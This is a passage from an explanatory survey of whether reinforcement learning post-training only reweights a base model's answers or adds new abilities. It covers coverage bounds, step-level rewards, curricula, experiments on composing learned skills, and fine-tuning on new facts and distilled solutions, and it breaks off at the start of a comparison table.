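Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, do include training. They count two costs separately: the answers an algorithm draws from a model, and the answers it sends for scoring. Their coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the reweighting optimum $q^*$ raises the probability of any answer:

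$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{q^*(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\le e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. If correct answers start at 1% and β is 0.1, the coefficient is about 100, the number of attempts the base model needs per success.

With rewards scaled so that $R_{\max}$ is 1, they prove that on some tasks any algorithm must either score at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw a number of samples proportional to the smallest of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ and $e^{\beta^2 d/2}$, where *d* is the number of features the model uses to describe an answer. The proof builds a task with one hidden answer worth finding and only one prompt, so the algorithm can't learn from easier problems. It can try parameter settings until one happens to favour that answer, which takes exponentially many tries as *d* grows, or it can sample the base model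 until the answer turns up.

The theorem limits the number of samples drawn from the base model, but far fewer answers may need scoring. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that samples heavily from the base model but scores a pair of answers only when they differ in a way that earlier pairs have not covered. The number of scored answers then doesn't depend on coverage. This would help where people do the scoring, and much less in mathematics, where generating the attempts takes most of the resources.

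### Exponentially many rewards

The strongest negative result applies to rewards themselves. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study answers of *N* tokens, each with *k* options, where every prompt has exactly one correct answer and the reward is 1 only if the whole answer matches it. Like Foster and colleagues, they train only the model's last layer.

They describe the base model $q$ by its *likelihood quantile*:

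$$\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)=\sup\left\{\alpha:\Pr_x\big(q(y^*(x)\mid x)\le\alpha\big)\le\varepsilon\right\}$$

Sort the prompts by how likely the base model is to answer them correctly. $\mathcal{Q}_q(0.1)$ is the probability found a tenth of the way up from the bottom. A learner that wants an error rate below 10% can give up on the worst prompts, but only until it reaches that level. Apart from logarithmic factors, a version of policy gradient needs about

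$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward queries, where γ measures how clearly the features separate the right next token from the wrong ones. A matching lower bound shows that, for some tasks, no method with the same access can avoid the cost of $1/\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)$. If the worst prompts are ones where the base model does no better than guessing at random, that cost is $k^N$.

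Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu illustrate this with a synthetic task in which *N* is 128 and *k* is 32, so $k^N$ has 193 digits. The prompts cluster around 32 centres, and for four of these the base model gave the correct answer a probability below one in a trillion. After 4,000 steps with 1,024 attempts each, training with whole-answer rewards had not raised that probability for any of the four.

They also prove that pre-training can't remove the barrier in the worst case. To lift $\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)$ above random guessing, pre-training needs about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples, and with somewhat more, supervised training alone reduces the error to about ε. Reinforcement learning would then add almost nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the steep gains developers see in practice.

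One reason for the mismatch is that the base model in the lower bound has a fair chance of success on most prompts and none on the rest, whereas measured success rates tend to fall off gradually. If the share of problems with a success rate below α shrinks like $\alpha^{0.3}$, the exponent used earlier as an example, then $\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)$ shrinks like $\varepsilon^{3.3}$, and halving the error takes about ten times as many queries. The number of queries is then large but not exponential in the length of the answer, provided that the power law still holds at success rates too low for anyone to have checked.

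A theorem that counts only one exact text as correct also makes the base model look far worse than it is, because a real mathematics problem has an enormous number of acceptable solutions.

To test the theory on real models, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu drew 64 answers per problem on MATH-500 from Qwen3-8B and its base model. Both models scored zero on the hardest problems, which the researchers took as a sign that post-training had not extended the base model's support. But a model with a success rate of 1% or more could still fail all 64 times, so the result doesn't show whether post-training extended the support.

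| | What can become very large | Feedback | Use of other prompts | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | samples per prompt | best answer picked by its reward | none | no training after the base model |
| Foster and colleagues | samples from the model | score for the whole answer | none, as the task has one prompt | worst-case task, only the last layer trains |
| Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu | reward queries | pass or fail for the whole answer | possible, but useless in the worst case | one correct answer per prompt, only the last layer trains |

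The entry on other prompts for Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu follows from their lower bound, which holds for features chosen to make the task as hard as possible. Under those features, a learner that has mastered all the easy prompts still needs about $k^N$ queries for the rest, even though it uses the same parameters for every prompt and so practice on easy prompts could in principle help with hard ones.

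### A reward at each stage

Feedback before the end of the answer removes the need for exponentially many samples. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.05. It then produces a fully correct solution about once in 10 trillion attempts. With a checker for each step, as in the earlier nine-decision problem, it needs about 20 samples per step, or 200 in all.

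Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove the general version. If a reward after every token shows whether the answer is correct so far, the $k^N$ in the worst-case bound becomes $Nk$, apart from logarithmic factors. For ten tokens with 20 options each, $k^N$ is about 10 trillion and $Nk$ is 200, the same numbers as in the example. In the synthetic task, step-by-step rewards also raised the average success rate on the four centres where whole-answer rewards had failed.

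Training with stage rewards works without any retrying. At first, one attempt in 20 completes the first step and earns a reward. Suppose training raises the probability of that step to 0.95, then does the same for each later step in turn. After the first stage, the model completes the second step about once in 21 attempts, while the base model does so once in 400. By the tenth stage, a success still appears about once in 32 attempts. The number of attempts needed at each stage depends on the current model's coverage, so getting one success at each of the ten stages takes about 255 attempts in total. A real run would need many successes per stage, but even a thousand per stage would take about 255,000 attempts.

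The checker supplies information that a whole-answer reward does not, and someone has to provide that information. The checker doesn't have to be perfect. If 5% of steps are good and the checker wrongly approves 5% of the bad ones, nearly half of the approved steps will be wrong, and only about one approved solution in 800 will be entirely correct. Finding a correct one takes about 80,000 samples and a reliable check of the final answer. That is 400 times as many samples as with a perfect checker, but 100 million times fewer than sampling whole solutions would take.

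Foster and colleagues show that even whole-answer rewards can sometimes be enough. Their step-by-step algorithm learns from the last token backwards, sampling continuations from partial answers. The amount of work it needs depends on how much the optimum raises the probability of each token. That factor can be at most 2 when the factor for a whole answer of *H* tokens is $2^H$ or more. The algorithm relies on the strong assumption that the value of a partial answer is a linear function of its features, so that learning the value of one partial answer also reveals the value of others. Foster and colleagues describe the algorithm as a proof of concept.

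Solving the problem in stages moves the difficulty to the least likely step. If one of the ten steps needs an idea that the base model produces once in a billion attempts, confirming the other nine won't help the model find that idea.

### Learning from easier problems

Generalisation offers another way round, and it needs no checker for partial solutions. It relies on the parameters that all prompts share.

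Improvements at each step multiply over a long solution. If practice on easier problems raises the chance of getting each step of a ten-step problem right from 0.05 to 0.5, the chance of a complete solution rises by a factor of ten billion, to about one in 1,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then improve on the hard problem, even though no earlier attempt at it had earned a reward. The mixture of easy and hard stars seems to have worked this way.

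Choosing which problems to practise can save a lot of computation, but it doesn't always extend what a model can reach. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that uses a checker to pick its own training problems. It trains a model to modest accuracy on a small batch, finds the problems this model gets wrong, trains the next model mostly on those, and repeats. The final answer is the one most of these models give. This is boosting, a classic method for combining weak predictors.

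Let *d* measure the complexity of the class of models, let ε be the target error rate, and suppose that the base model produces the correct reasoning with probability at least 1/*C* on every prompt. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of attempts the learner must generate falls from

$$\frac{dC}{\varepsilon}\quad\text{to}\quad dC+\frac{d}{\varepsilon}$$

With *d* = 1,000, *C* = 10,000 and ε = 1%, the number of attempts needed falls from a billion to about 10 million. Poor coverage still requires extra attempts, but that extra number no longer grows with the accuracy required. Some practical systems use a rougher version of the idea. For example, DAPO, a 2025 system for reinforcement learning, drops prompts on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

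The method that gives these savings depends on the base model in the same way. If the base model covers the correct reasoning for a prompt too poorly, the method abandons that prompt. The proof also assumes a perfect checker, one correct answer per prompt and models that always give the same output for the same input.

A companion paper, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), proves that a learner can extend coverage if it makes its own easier problems. The setting is a computation that repeatedly applies one unknown rule, such as keeping a running total modulo 7. The current state contains everything the next step needs, so any stretch of a long computation is itself a short problem. The learner cuts problems of length *T* into pieces, learns to solve those, and joins the solutions.

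The base model then needs coverage only at some short length *B* instead of the full length *T*. In the earlier 200-decision problem, the base model would almost never complete the full solution, but it would get a 10-step piece right 35% of the time. The theorem covers only deterministic rules whose next state depends only on the current state and input. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong simplification for language models, which can attend to their whole history, and they soften it by letting one state represent a block of tokens.

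### What games have that language tasks lack

Networks have learned chess and Go from random parameters, so poor initial coverage does not always prevent reinforcement learning from succeeding. A random network assigns a vanishingly small probability to a superhuman game of Go, yet AlphaZero, the best-known of these programs, learned to play at that level. The conditions that made this possible are mostly the ones that the negative theorems exclude.

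A player that trains against copies of itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Under the usual scoring rules for Go, every game has a winner, even when both players move at random, so each result gives a full bit of information, starting with the first game. A fixed mathematics problem, by contrast, doesn't get easier for a weak solver. A random network choosing from 100,000 tokens would write a particular 20-token answer on average once in $10^{100}$ attempts, and would be marked wrong every time before that.

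Games also provide feedback on single moves. The rules define every legal move and its result exactly, so a program can return to any position and look ahead from it. AlphaZero's search usually found better moves than its network alone, and the network then trained to predict the search's moves. In effect, the program turned the results of whole games into a reward for each move. The board also shows nearly everything that matters for the rest of the game, much as the state does in the companion paper's computations, so what the program learns from one position applies to similar ones.

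Among language tasks, formal proof comes closest to this, since a proof checker can verify each step and report what remains to be proved. But an unproved theorem gives no reward, and a valid step may not lead to a proof. In most other tasks, a partial argument has no score. Generating problems at the right difficulty could replace the equally matched opponent, but there is little theory on this. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* assumes a fixed base model and lists as open questions both self-play and training in which the current model replaces the base model each round.

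### Is it still selection?

There is a good formal case for saying yes. Suppose each stage of training follows the reweighting formula exactly, with the model from the previous stage in place of the base model and $R_i$ as the reward for stage *i*. After *m* stages on one prompt, the result is

$$q_m(y\mid x)\propto p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{R_1(x,y)+\dots+R_m(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is a single reweighting of the base model, with the stage rewards added together. In the ten-step example, each stage raises the probability of one step from 1 in 20 to 19 in 20, a factor of 19, so ten stages multiply the probability of getting all ten steps right by $19^{10}$, or about 6 trillion. The staged run therefore reaches a distribution that the original formula already allowed. Training only favoured things the current model had already produced. Biologists also use "selection" for a process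 that builds an eye over many generations, though no early ancestor had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being born with one.

The argument against a hard limit starts from how developers would use the selection account, which is to find a trained model's answers by sampling the base model. In the ten-step example, a developer could sample the base model a billion times without seeing a correct solution, yet a modest training run would produce a model that solves the problem 60% of the time. By the definition of effective support, training has made a new answer reachable.

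Generalisation strengthens this second case. If training never rewards any answer to a hard prompt, every $R_i$ for that prompt is zero and the formula predicts no change. Any improvement on that prompt must come from the network generalising what it learned through selection on easier prompts.

The disagreement is partly about what "selection" means. If the word covers repeated rounds of selection, the base model's samples don't set a limit on what training can reach. Those samples can still show how often the model gets each step right. A step with a 5% success rate will almost always succeed at least once in 100 attempts, even if ten such steps in a row almost never do.

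## Can training combine known skills into new ones?

In the ten-step example, the base model got each step right only one time in 20, so training had to improve both the individual steps and the model's ability to combine them. Some experiments separate these two kinds of improvement. Researchers first teach a model a few basic skills, known as primitives or atomic skills, until it performs each one reliably. They withhold every problem that needs two of them together, and then see what reinforcement learning adds. Any gain should come from composition, which means carrying out several primitives in the right order without help.

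### Teaching f and g apart

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 short Python functions that change a string. One removes the vowels, another sorts the characters, and another puts double angle brackets around every character. Each function had a meaningless name such as func_16, so a model could not guess what the function did from its name or from pre-training data.

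Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in two stages. In the first, the model solved problems with a single function while the function's code was in the prompt. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these solutions, so it had to memorise what each function name stood for. In the second stage, the model saw only the names, in problems such as func_2(func_16(x)), and earned a reward for the right final string. The test problems used a different set of functions from the training problems, and the model had learned each of these functions individually but had never practised combining them.

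A Level *n* problem nests *n* functions. Reinforcement learning on single functions brought Level 1 accuracy to about 90% but left Level 2 below 25% and the deeper levels near zero. Reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems brought accuracy to 64% on Level 2, and to 27% on Level 3 and about 15% on Level 4, although the model had never trained on a problem with three or four functions. Level 4 accuracy was about 1% after training on single functions.

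Supervised fine-tuning on the same Level 2 problems taught the model very little. Yuan and colleagues had the model attempt the problems, fine-tuned it on its own correct attempts, and repeated the process. Accuracy reached only 15% on Level 2 and never passed 2.6% on Level 3. One possible reason is that several of the functions often leave a string unchanged. Removing repeated letters does nothing to "planet", for example. A model that skips such a function still gets the right answer, so fine-tuning on correct attempts trains it to keep skipping. Reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely, so it discourages skipping a function when applying it would have changed the answer.

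Yuan and colleagues used the model Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort Level 3 answers by type of mistake. Before training on composed problems, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting, for instance by working through only one function, and more than a third misread it. After reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems, no answer ignored the nesting, and the most common failure was a mistake within a single function. Some of these mistakes are expected, because the single-function problems used strings of 3 to 10 characters, whereas the bracket function turns ten characters into fifty, which the next function then has to process.

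The improvement also carried over to Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basic skills of both tasks, then applied reinforcement learning to the string problems alone. Its accuracy on three-number Countdown problems rose from about 17% to 35% when the string problems included compositions, but only to about 20% when they didn't. A model that had the composition training but not the Countdown basics failed completely.

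These results are weaker evidence against selection at Level 2 than the study's title suggests. The first-stage model already had a high pass@*k* on two-function problems, and the trained model's lead there shrank as *k* grew. The training also skipped any problem on which all 16 attempts succeeded or all 16 failed. Every update therefore came from a problem the model had just solved at least once, as selection among complete answers requires.

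Selection explains the gains on deeper problems less well. At Level 5, the trained model's lead over the first-stage model grew from about 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. The reweighting formula predicts no change at this level, because training never rewarded an answer to a Level 5 problem. The model seems to have learned a general procedure at Level 2 (work out the inner function, write down the result, apply the next function to it) and used it on deeper ones.

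The model may not have learned that procedure from scratch, though. Nested function calls are common in code, so the original Llama had probably been trained on many of them. The first stage then trained it on 116,000 examples with exactly one function each, which could explain why it so often ignored the nesting afterwards. If so, reinforcement learning partly restored a behavior that fine-tuning had suppressed. Testing the original Llama on nested calls, with the code of every function provided, would show how much of the procedure it already knew.

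### Whole solutions and single skills

Qu argues that the question of whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or amplifies them has no answer until we know the state of the model it starts from. Qu proposes measuring that state along two axes. The first is effective support for complete solutions, estimated by pass@*k* at the largest affordable *k*. The second is *primitive coverage*. For each skill $s_j$ in a reference solution, the tester supplies the correct intermediate state, names the operation to perform, and measures the model's success rate $q_j$. The coverage of a problem $x$ is the lowest of these rates,

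$$c(x)=\min_j q_j(x),$$

because one unreliable step can block the whole solution. The two axes give three regimes:

| Regime | Complete solutions | Primitives | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | within reach | mastered | ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Composition-limited | rare or never seen | mastered | reinforcement learning if some attempts earn a reward; otherwise worked compositions, easier problems or intermediate rewards |
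| Acquisition-limited | rare or never seen | missing or unreliable | teaching the missing skill first, by supervised training or distillation |

A model could also solve whole problems while failing tests of the parts. Qu treats this as a sign that the tester has divided the task wrongly, or that the model has memorised answers or found a shortcut.

Qu tested the framework with the two operations on five-digit strings from the Gemma experiment. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit. Each problem asks for two to four operations, including both F and G. For example, F followed by G turns 41732 into 17324 and then 47324. A program checks every intermediate string, so a correct final answer gets no credit if an earlier step is wrong.

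Supervised training produced six versions of each of three small models. Some versions learned F alone and others learned both operations. Some then saw 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed sequences. All received the same reinforcement learning, with 150 updates and three random seeds. The table gives success rates in percent on 150 held-out problems, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B pass@1 | Qwen3-1.7B pass@64 | Gemma-3-1B pass@1 | Gemma-3-1B pass@64 | Qwen2.5-1.5B pass@1 | Qwen2.5-1.5B pass@64 |
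|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, 100 mixtures | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, 300 mixtures | 0.3 → 17.2 | 3.3 → 37.6 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 0.5 → 39.9 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, 100 mixtures | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 4.6 → 31.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
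| F and G, 300 mixtures | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 19.2 → 86.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

The fourth row is the test of composition and includes the Gemma result described earlier. All three models performed F and G almost perfectly when tested on each separately, so they had the same position on both axes, but only Gemma improved. If Gemma solved each of the six training problems in its logs once, its success rate before reinforcement learning was about one in 21,000 attempts.

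A few worked examples made a large difference to the other two models, both Qwen. With 100 mixtures, they solved some held-out problems before reinforcement learning and ended at 45.2% and 31.1%. With 300, they ended at 98.8% and 86.8%. Reinforcement learning also increased the number of problems the models could solve at least once in repeated attempts. Qwen3 with F and 300 mixtures solved 5 of the 150 problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning and about 56 after.

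Primitive coverage predicted less than support for complete solutions did. Models trained on G only within 300 worked mixtures scored at most 1% on G alone, so they would count as acquisition-limited in Qu's framework. Yet they used G correctly in some longer sequences, and reinforcement learning raised their scores to 17–40%. Qu concedes that the experiments don't establish that primitive coverage adds predictive power beyond support.

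Knowing the parts did seem to reduce the number of demonstrations a model needed. One hundred mixtures did nothing for the models that knew only F, and a lot for those that knew both operations. (The second group had also received more supervised training overall, which may account for some of the difference.)

In the fourth row, Gemma's pass@1 of 47.6% almost equals its pass@64 of 50.0%, so after training it solved most problems either nearly every time or never. Only 22 sequences of two to four operations contain both F and G, so the 150 test problems must repeat sequences with different digits. Gemma would get these scores if it had learned about half of the 22 sequences as fixed routines. Averaging one failed run with two good ones would also produce them, and the published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

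### Why other studies disagree

Conclusions from other experiments on composition vary on whether reinforcement learning can create new skills, but the experiments differ in what the training rewarded, what the starting model could do, and what kind of combination the test required.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of mathematical skills, with each problem using only one skill, and then tested it on problems that need both. The model became much better at the separate skills. On problems about rotated polygons, for example, it started at 13% and gained nearly 70 points. On the combined problems, most gains were either around 6 points or zero. *OMEGA* concludes that reinforcement learning has only a modest effect on composition, while Yuan and colleagues conclude that it teaches composition. But Yuan's model also failed to compose when it trained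 only on single functions, so the two studies' results agree on this kind of training.

Training on composed tasks works better than training on individual skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on composed tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for composed tasks. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained a model only on chains of three operations. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, adding reinforcement learning raised its accuracy by 43.7 points on single operations and by about 40 points on average on unseen chains of two to eight operations. Reinforcement learning on single operations helped much less. This makes sense because the reward for a composed problem depends on doing each operation correctly and combining them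 correctly, while the reward for a single operation doesn't depend on combining anything.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applies this by automatically linking ordinary problems, so that the answer to the first becomes a quantity in the second. On chains of three problems, a 4B model trained on these pairs reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% when trained on unlinked problems. For a 30B model, accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. These models could already compose fairly often, so the gains may reflect better execution. If the three parts of a chain are independent, an increase in the 4B model's success rate on each part from 74% to 89% would account for its improvement.

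The most pessimistic result arose because the starting models had never seen the skills combined. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, trained transformers of about 45 million parameters from scratch on 67 million synthetic examples. One operation replaced each character according to a fixed table, and the other moved the first character to the end. The pre-training examples applied each operation twice in a row but never mixed the two. The models scored 0% on mixed sequences both before and after GRPO, even when GRPO trained on mixed sequences directly. When 2.5% of the pre-training examples were mixed, the models scored 75% on mixed sequences, and GRPO added up to 10 points.

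Ni and colleagues also use the reweighting formula to argue that GRPO cannot find solutions absent from the base model. If the base model gives correct answers a total probability of $Q$, the gain from training can be at most

$$\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)Q$$

This limit still allows large gains. At β = 0.1, the factor in front of $Q$ is about 22,000. A model that starts with one success in 21,000 attempts, as Gemma may have done, would end at about 51% under the exact formula, close to Gemma's actual 47.6%. So pure reweighting allows Gemma's jump from no observed success.

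One of Ni's own results goes against the pessimistic summary. Models pre-trained only on two- and three-step chains scored 0% on one-step problems, and GRPO on one-step problems raised their score by 6 points. The models had practised the single step only as part of longer chains, much as Qu's models had practised G.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found the same dependence on worked examples in problems that chain several calculations over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements). When the supervised training included two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts. Without two-part chains in the supervised training, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model had the individual skills. The paper describes its result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues, whose model received no worked compositions.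 Prior exposure to nested calls could explain the difference, because an 8B model with code in its pre-training data may not need to be shown how to chain two functions.

The quality of the demonstrations also seems to matter. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports that Qwen3 and Llama models, writing programs in a small language for grid puzzles, learned composition from a handful of examples when no shorter route gave the same result, but not from ten times as many examples with shortcuts. Reinforcement learning maintained the ability but did not extend it to deeper compositions. The finding may also help explain why supervised fine-tuning failed in Yuan's experiment, since a string problem has a shortcut when one of its two functions changes nothing.

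A model can sometimes produce its own demonstrations. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models solve the parts of a problem, joined the answers by a fixed rule, and trained the models on the result. For addition, the rule joins 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 into 1133 + 2244 = 3377. The rule fails when a carry crosses the boundary between the joined parts. For example, joining 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 gives 1160 + 2245 = 33105, but the correct sum is 3405. Training on such labels without filtering them made the models worse after an initial gain. They also found that a short warm-up on composed examples could get reinforcement learning started on tasks where direct exploration rarely succeeds.

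*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared pass@*k* before and after reinforcement learning, for *k* from 1 to 512, on questions that require combining information in the prompt with information from memory. When the starting model was good enough at both skills, the trained model stayed ahead at every *k*, which the paper calls synthesis. Otherwise, the two models' scores converged, which it calls amplification. The lasting gap in the first case shows wider effective support, but it does not rule out reweighting. Qu's two Qwen models also show that mastering the component skills does not guarantee synthesis.

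The kind of combination matters as well. Yuan's and Qu's problems are chains, in which each operation takes the previous result as its input. *OMEGA* deliberately excluded problems that a model could solve by applying two skills in sequence. One of its examples asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$, after training on the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and on finding the real roots of polynomials. The polynomials factor into

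$$(x^2+1)(x^3-1)\quad\text{and}\quad(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

so the answer is $x^2+1$. Finding the real roots of both would not reveal it, because the roots are 1 for the first polynomial and ±2 for the second, and the shared factor has none. The model has to recognise that the method for whole numbers also works on polynomials, and neither set of training problems contains that idea.

How well a model combines simple operations depends partly on how they are arranged. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. Models trained only with reinforcement learning solved problems with tree shapes they had not seen in training, as well as larger problems. They mastered shallow, balanced trees such as (a + b) × (c − d) first, but remained unreliable on right-heavy trees such as a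 − (b − (c − d)). This may be because a model that writes an expression from left to right has to choose the outer numbers before it reaches the calculation they depend on.

### Is a combination a new skill?

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that systematically combines a model's existing abilities to solve problems it could not solve before. They point out that cognitive scientists also count composed skills as new when people learn them. A defender of the selection account can reject that definition and say the combined skill was latent in its parts.

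A good practical argument supports this view. A short script could call the model once for each function in a string problem and pass each output to the next call. If every call succeeded 90% of the time, as on single functions, the script would solve about 73% of Level 3 problems, though longer intermediate strings would lower that score. The model trained with reinforcement learning on Level 2 solves 27%. An ability that a few lines of code can elicit seems to be largely present already. The amount of training needed is further evidence. Gemma, which already knew F and G, reached 54.8% after training on 100 worked mixtures, before any reinforcement learning. Ni's small models, which started from random parameters, learned to mix from about 1.7 million examples (2.5% of 67 million).

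However, the script does the part of the job that the model could not do, which is to decide which operation comes next and pass the result along. Qu's two Qwen models performed F and G perfectly and still failed every mixture after reinforcement learning, so mastering the parts was not enough to combine them. Similarly, every computer program is a sequence of a few basic kinds of instruction, but a person who has learned the instructions cannot necessarily write a chess program. If the latent view counts no combination of known skills as new, then hardly any skill is new, and the view becomes as impossible to refute as the claim that a base model could already produce any string of tokens.

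Tasks also differ in how much the parts contain, as in two of Shin's experiments. In the addition task, a filter removed every training example with a carry across the boundary between blocks. The trained model still solved sums with such carries, possibly because it had learned to carry within a block and could do the same in a new position. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The rule for joining two strings kept the longer of their two runs, so it could never produce a label for a longer run that crossed the join. Accuracy on strings with such runs dropped sharply as the run grew, and was close to zero once the run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either part.

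## What can a stronger teacher pass on?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model samples, which is why Qu's two Qwen models needed worked examples before they could learn mixed problems. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's solution does not have this limit. The loss for a demonstration $y^*$ is $-\log p(y^*\mid x)$, and minimising it raises the probability of every token in the demonstration, even those the student would never have sampled. If the student gives the next token probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit has magnitude $1-p$, so it is largest for the least likely tokens.

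The earlier model with a single adjustable log-odds shows how much this matters. With rewards, the success rate grew at a speed of $\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$. With a demonstration, the same parameter gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,p(1-p)^2$$

Learning from a demonstration removes one factor of $p$ from the rate. With $\eta$ = 1, raising $p$ from one in a million to one half takes about 15 units of time with a demonstration and about a million with rewards. The estimate for rewards is optimistic because it assumes the exact gradient.

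Training on a demonstration only raises the probability of one text after one prompt, though. Whether the student has gained an ability depends on what carries over to other prompts.

### Facts the base model could not have seen

The simplest thing a teacher can pass on is a fact that postdates the base model's training data. The base model may guess such a fact, but it has no memory of it to select. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) fine-tuned three small instruction-tuned models on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs from biomedical articles published between May and August 2026, after all three models were released. It then tested them on 512 reworded questions about the same facts. After one pass through the data, SmolLM3-3B's accuracy rose by 21 points. Some of the questions hint at part of the answer, but the model had the same hints when it was tested before training.

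The side effects were severe. SmolLM3-3B's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 71% to 9%. Across the three models and two subject areas, the median answer to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, one fine-tuned model wrote a single sentence that included a capital letter. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no written answer, barely moved. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, so fine-tuning seems to have selected a terse way of answering while it added the facts. Shi and colleagues separated the two effects by also training each model to keep matching its original answers to general instructions. The average drop in score on five general tests then shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned just as many facts.

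Models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model each question 170 times with varying prompts, and labelled a fact unknown if no answer was right. During fine-tuning, the model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it fitted the known ones, though it learned all of them within 50 passes through the data. After training on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on other questions that it had always answered correctly dropped to 55.8%. Its accuracy on unknown facts outside the training set was only 3.2%, so learning some new facts barely helped it with others.

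Most of this damage can be avoided. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced a loss of about 15 points on known facts and cut it to about 2 by penalising drift from an earlier copy of the model. They attribute the loss to interference between similar names. Teaching a model that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan, but even a million facts about places with names like "Loc_fcfb42" did almost no harm. When they trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question-and-answer format but only 1% of the new facts.

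Models cannot always use the facts they have memorized. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught six models pairs of facts, such as which protein an embryo expresses and which drug targets that protein. The models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but correctly answered 5% to 18% of questions that chained two of them. Similarly, research summarised in *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that fine-tuning on "A is B" does not teach "B is A".

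New facts learned in post-training refute any version of the selection account that says post-training adds nothing. A defender can concede this without giving up much, since *LIMA* claimed only that pre-training supplies almost all of a model's knowledge, and knowing where Bergadena is doesn't make a model better at mathematics. The harder question is whether a teacher can pass on a skill.

### A distilled model above its base

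Yue and colleagues, whose reinforcement learning results provide the main evidence for selection, also report the best-known evidence that a teacher can pass on capabilities that selection from the base model cannot explain. They compared four related models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its instruction-tuned version, a version trained with reinforcement learning (Oat-Zero), and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@*k* curve was well above the base model's at every *k* they measured. They conclude that distillation brings in reasoning patterns that reinforcement learning does not.

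However, the distilled model and Oat-Zero also trained on different problems, and the distilled model's answers are much longer. Yue and colleagues report no test that controls for either difference. In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran a closer comparison from the same base model. They fine-tuned it on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 46,000 problems, and separately applied reinforcement learning to the same problems without the solutions. The table shows single-attempt accuracy in percent, and the average covers six tests.

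| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Average | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 16.4 | 6.9 | 65.1 | 31.4 | 1,542 |
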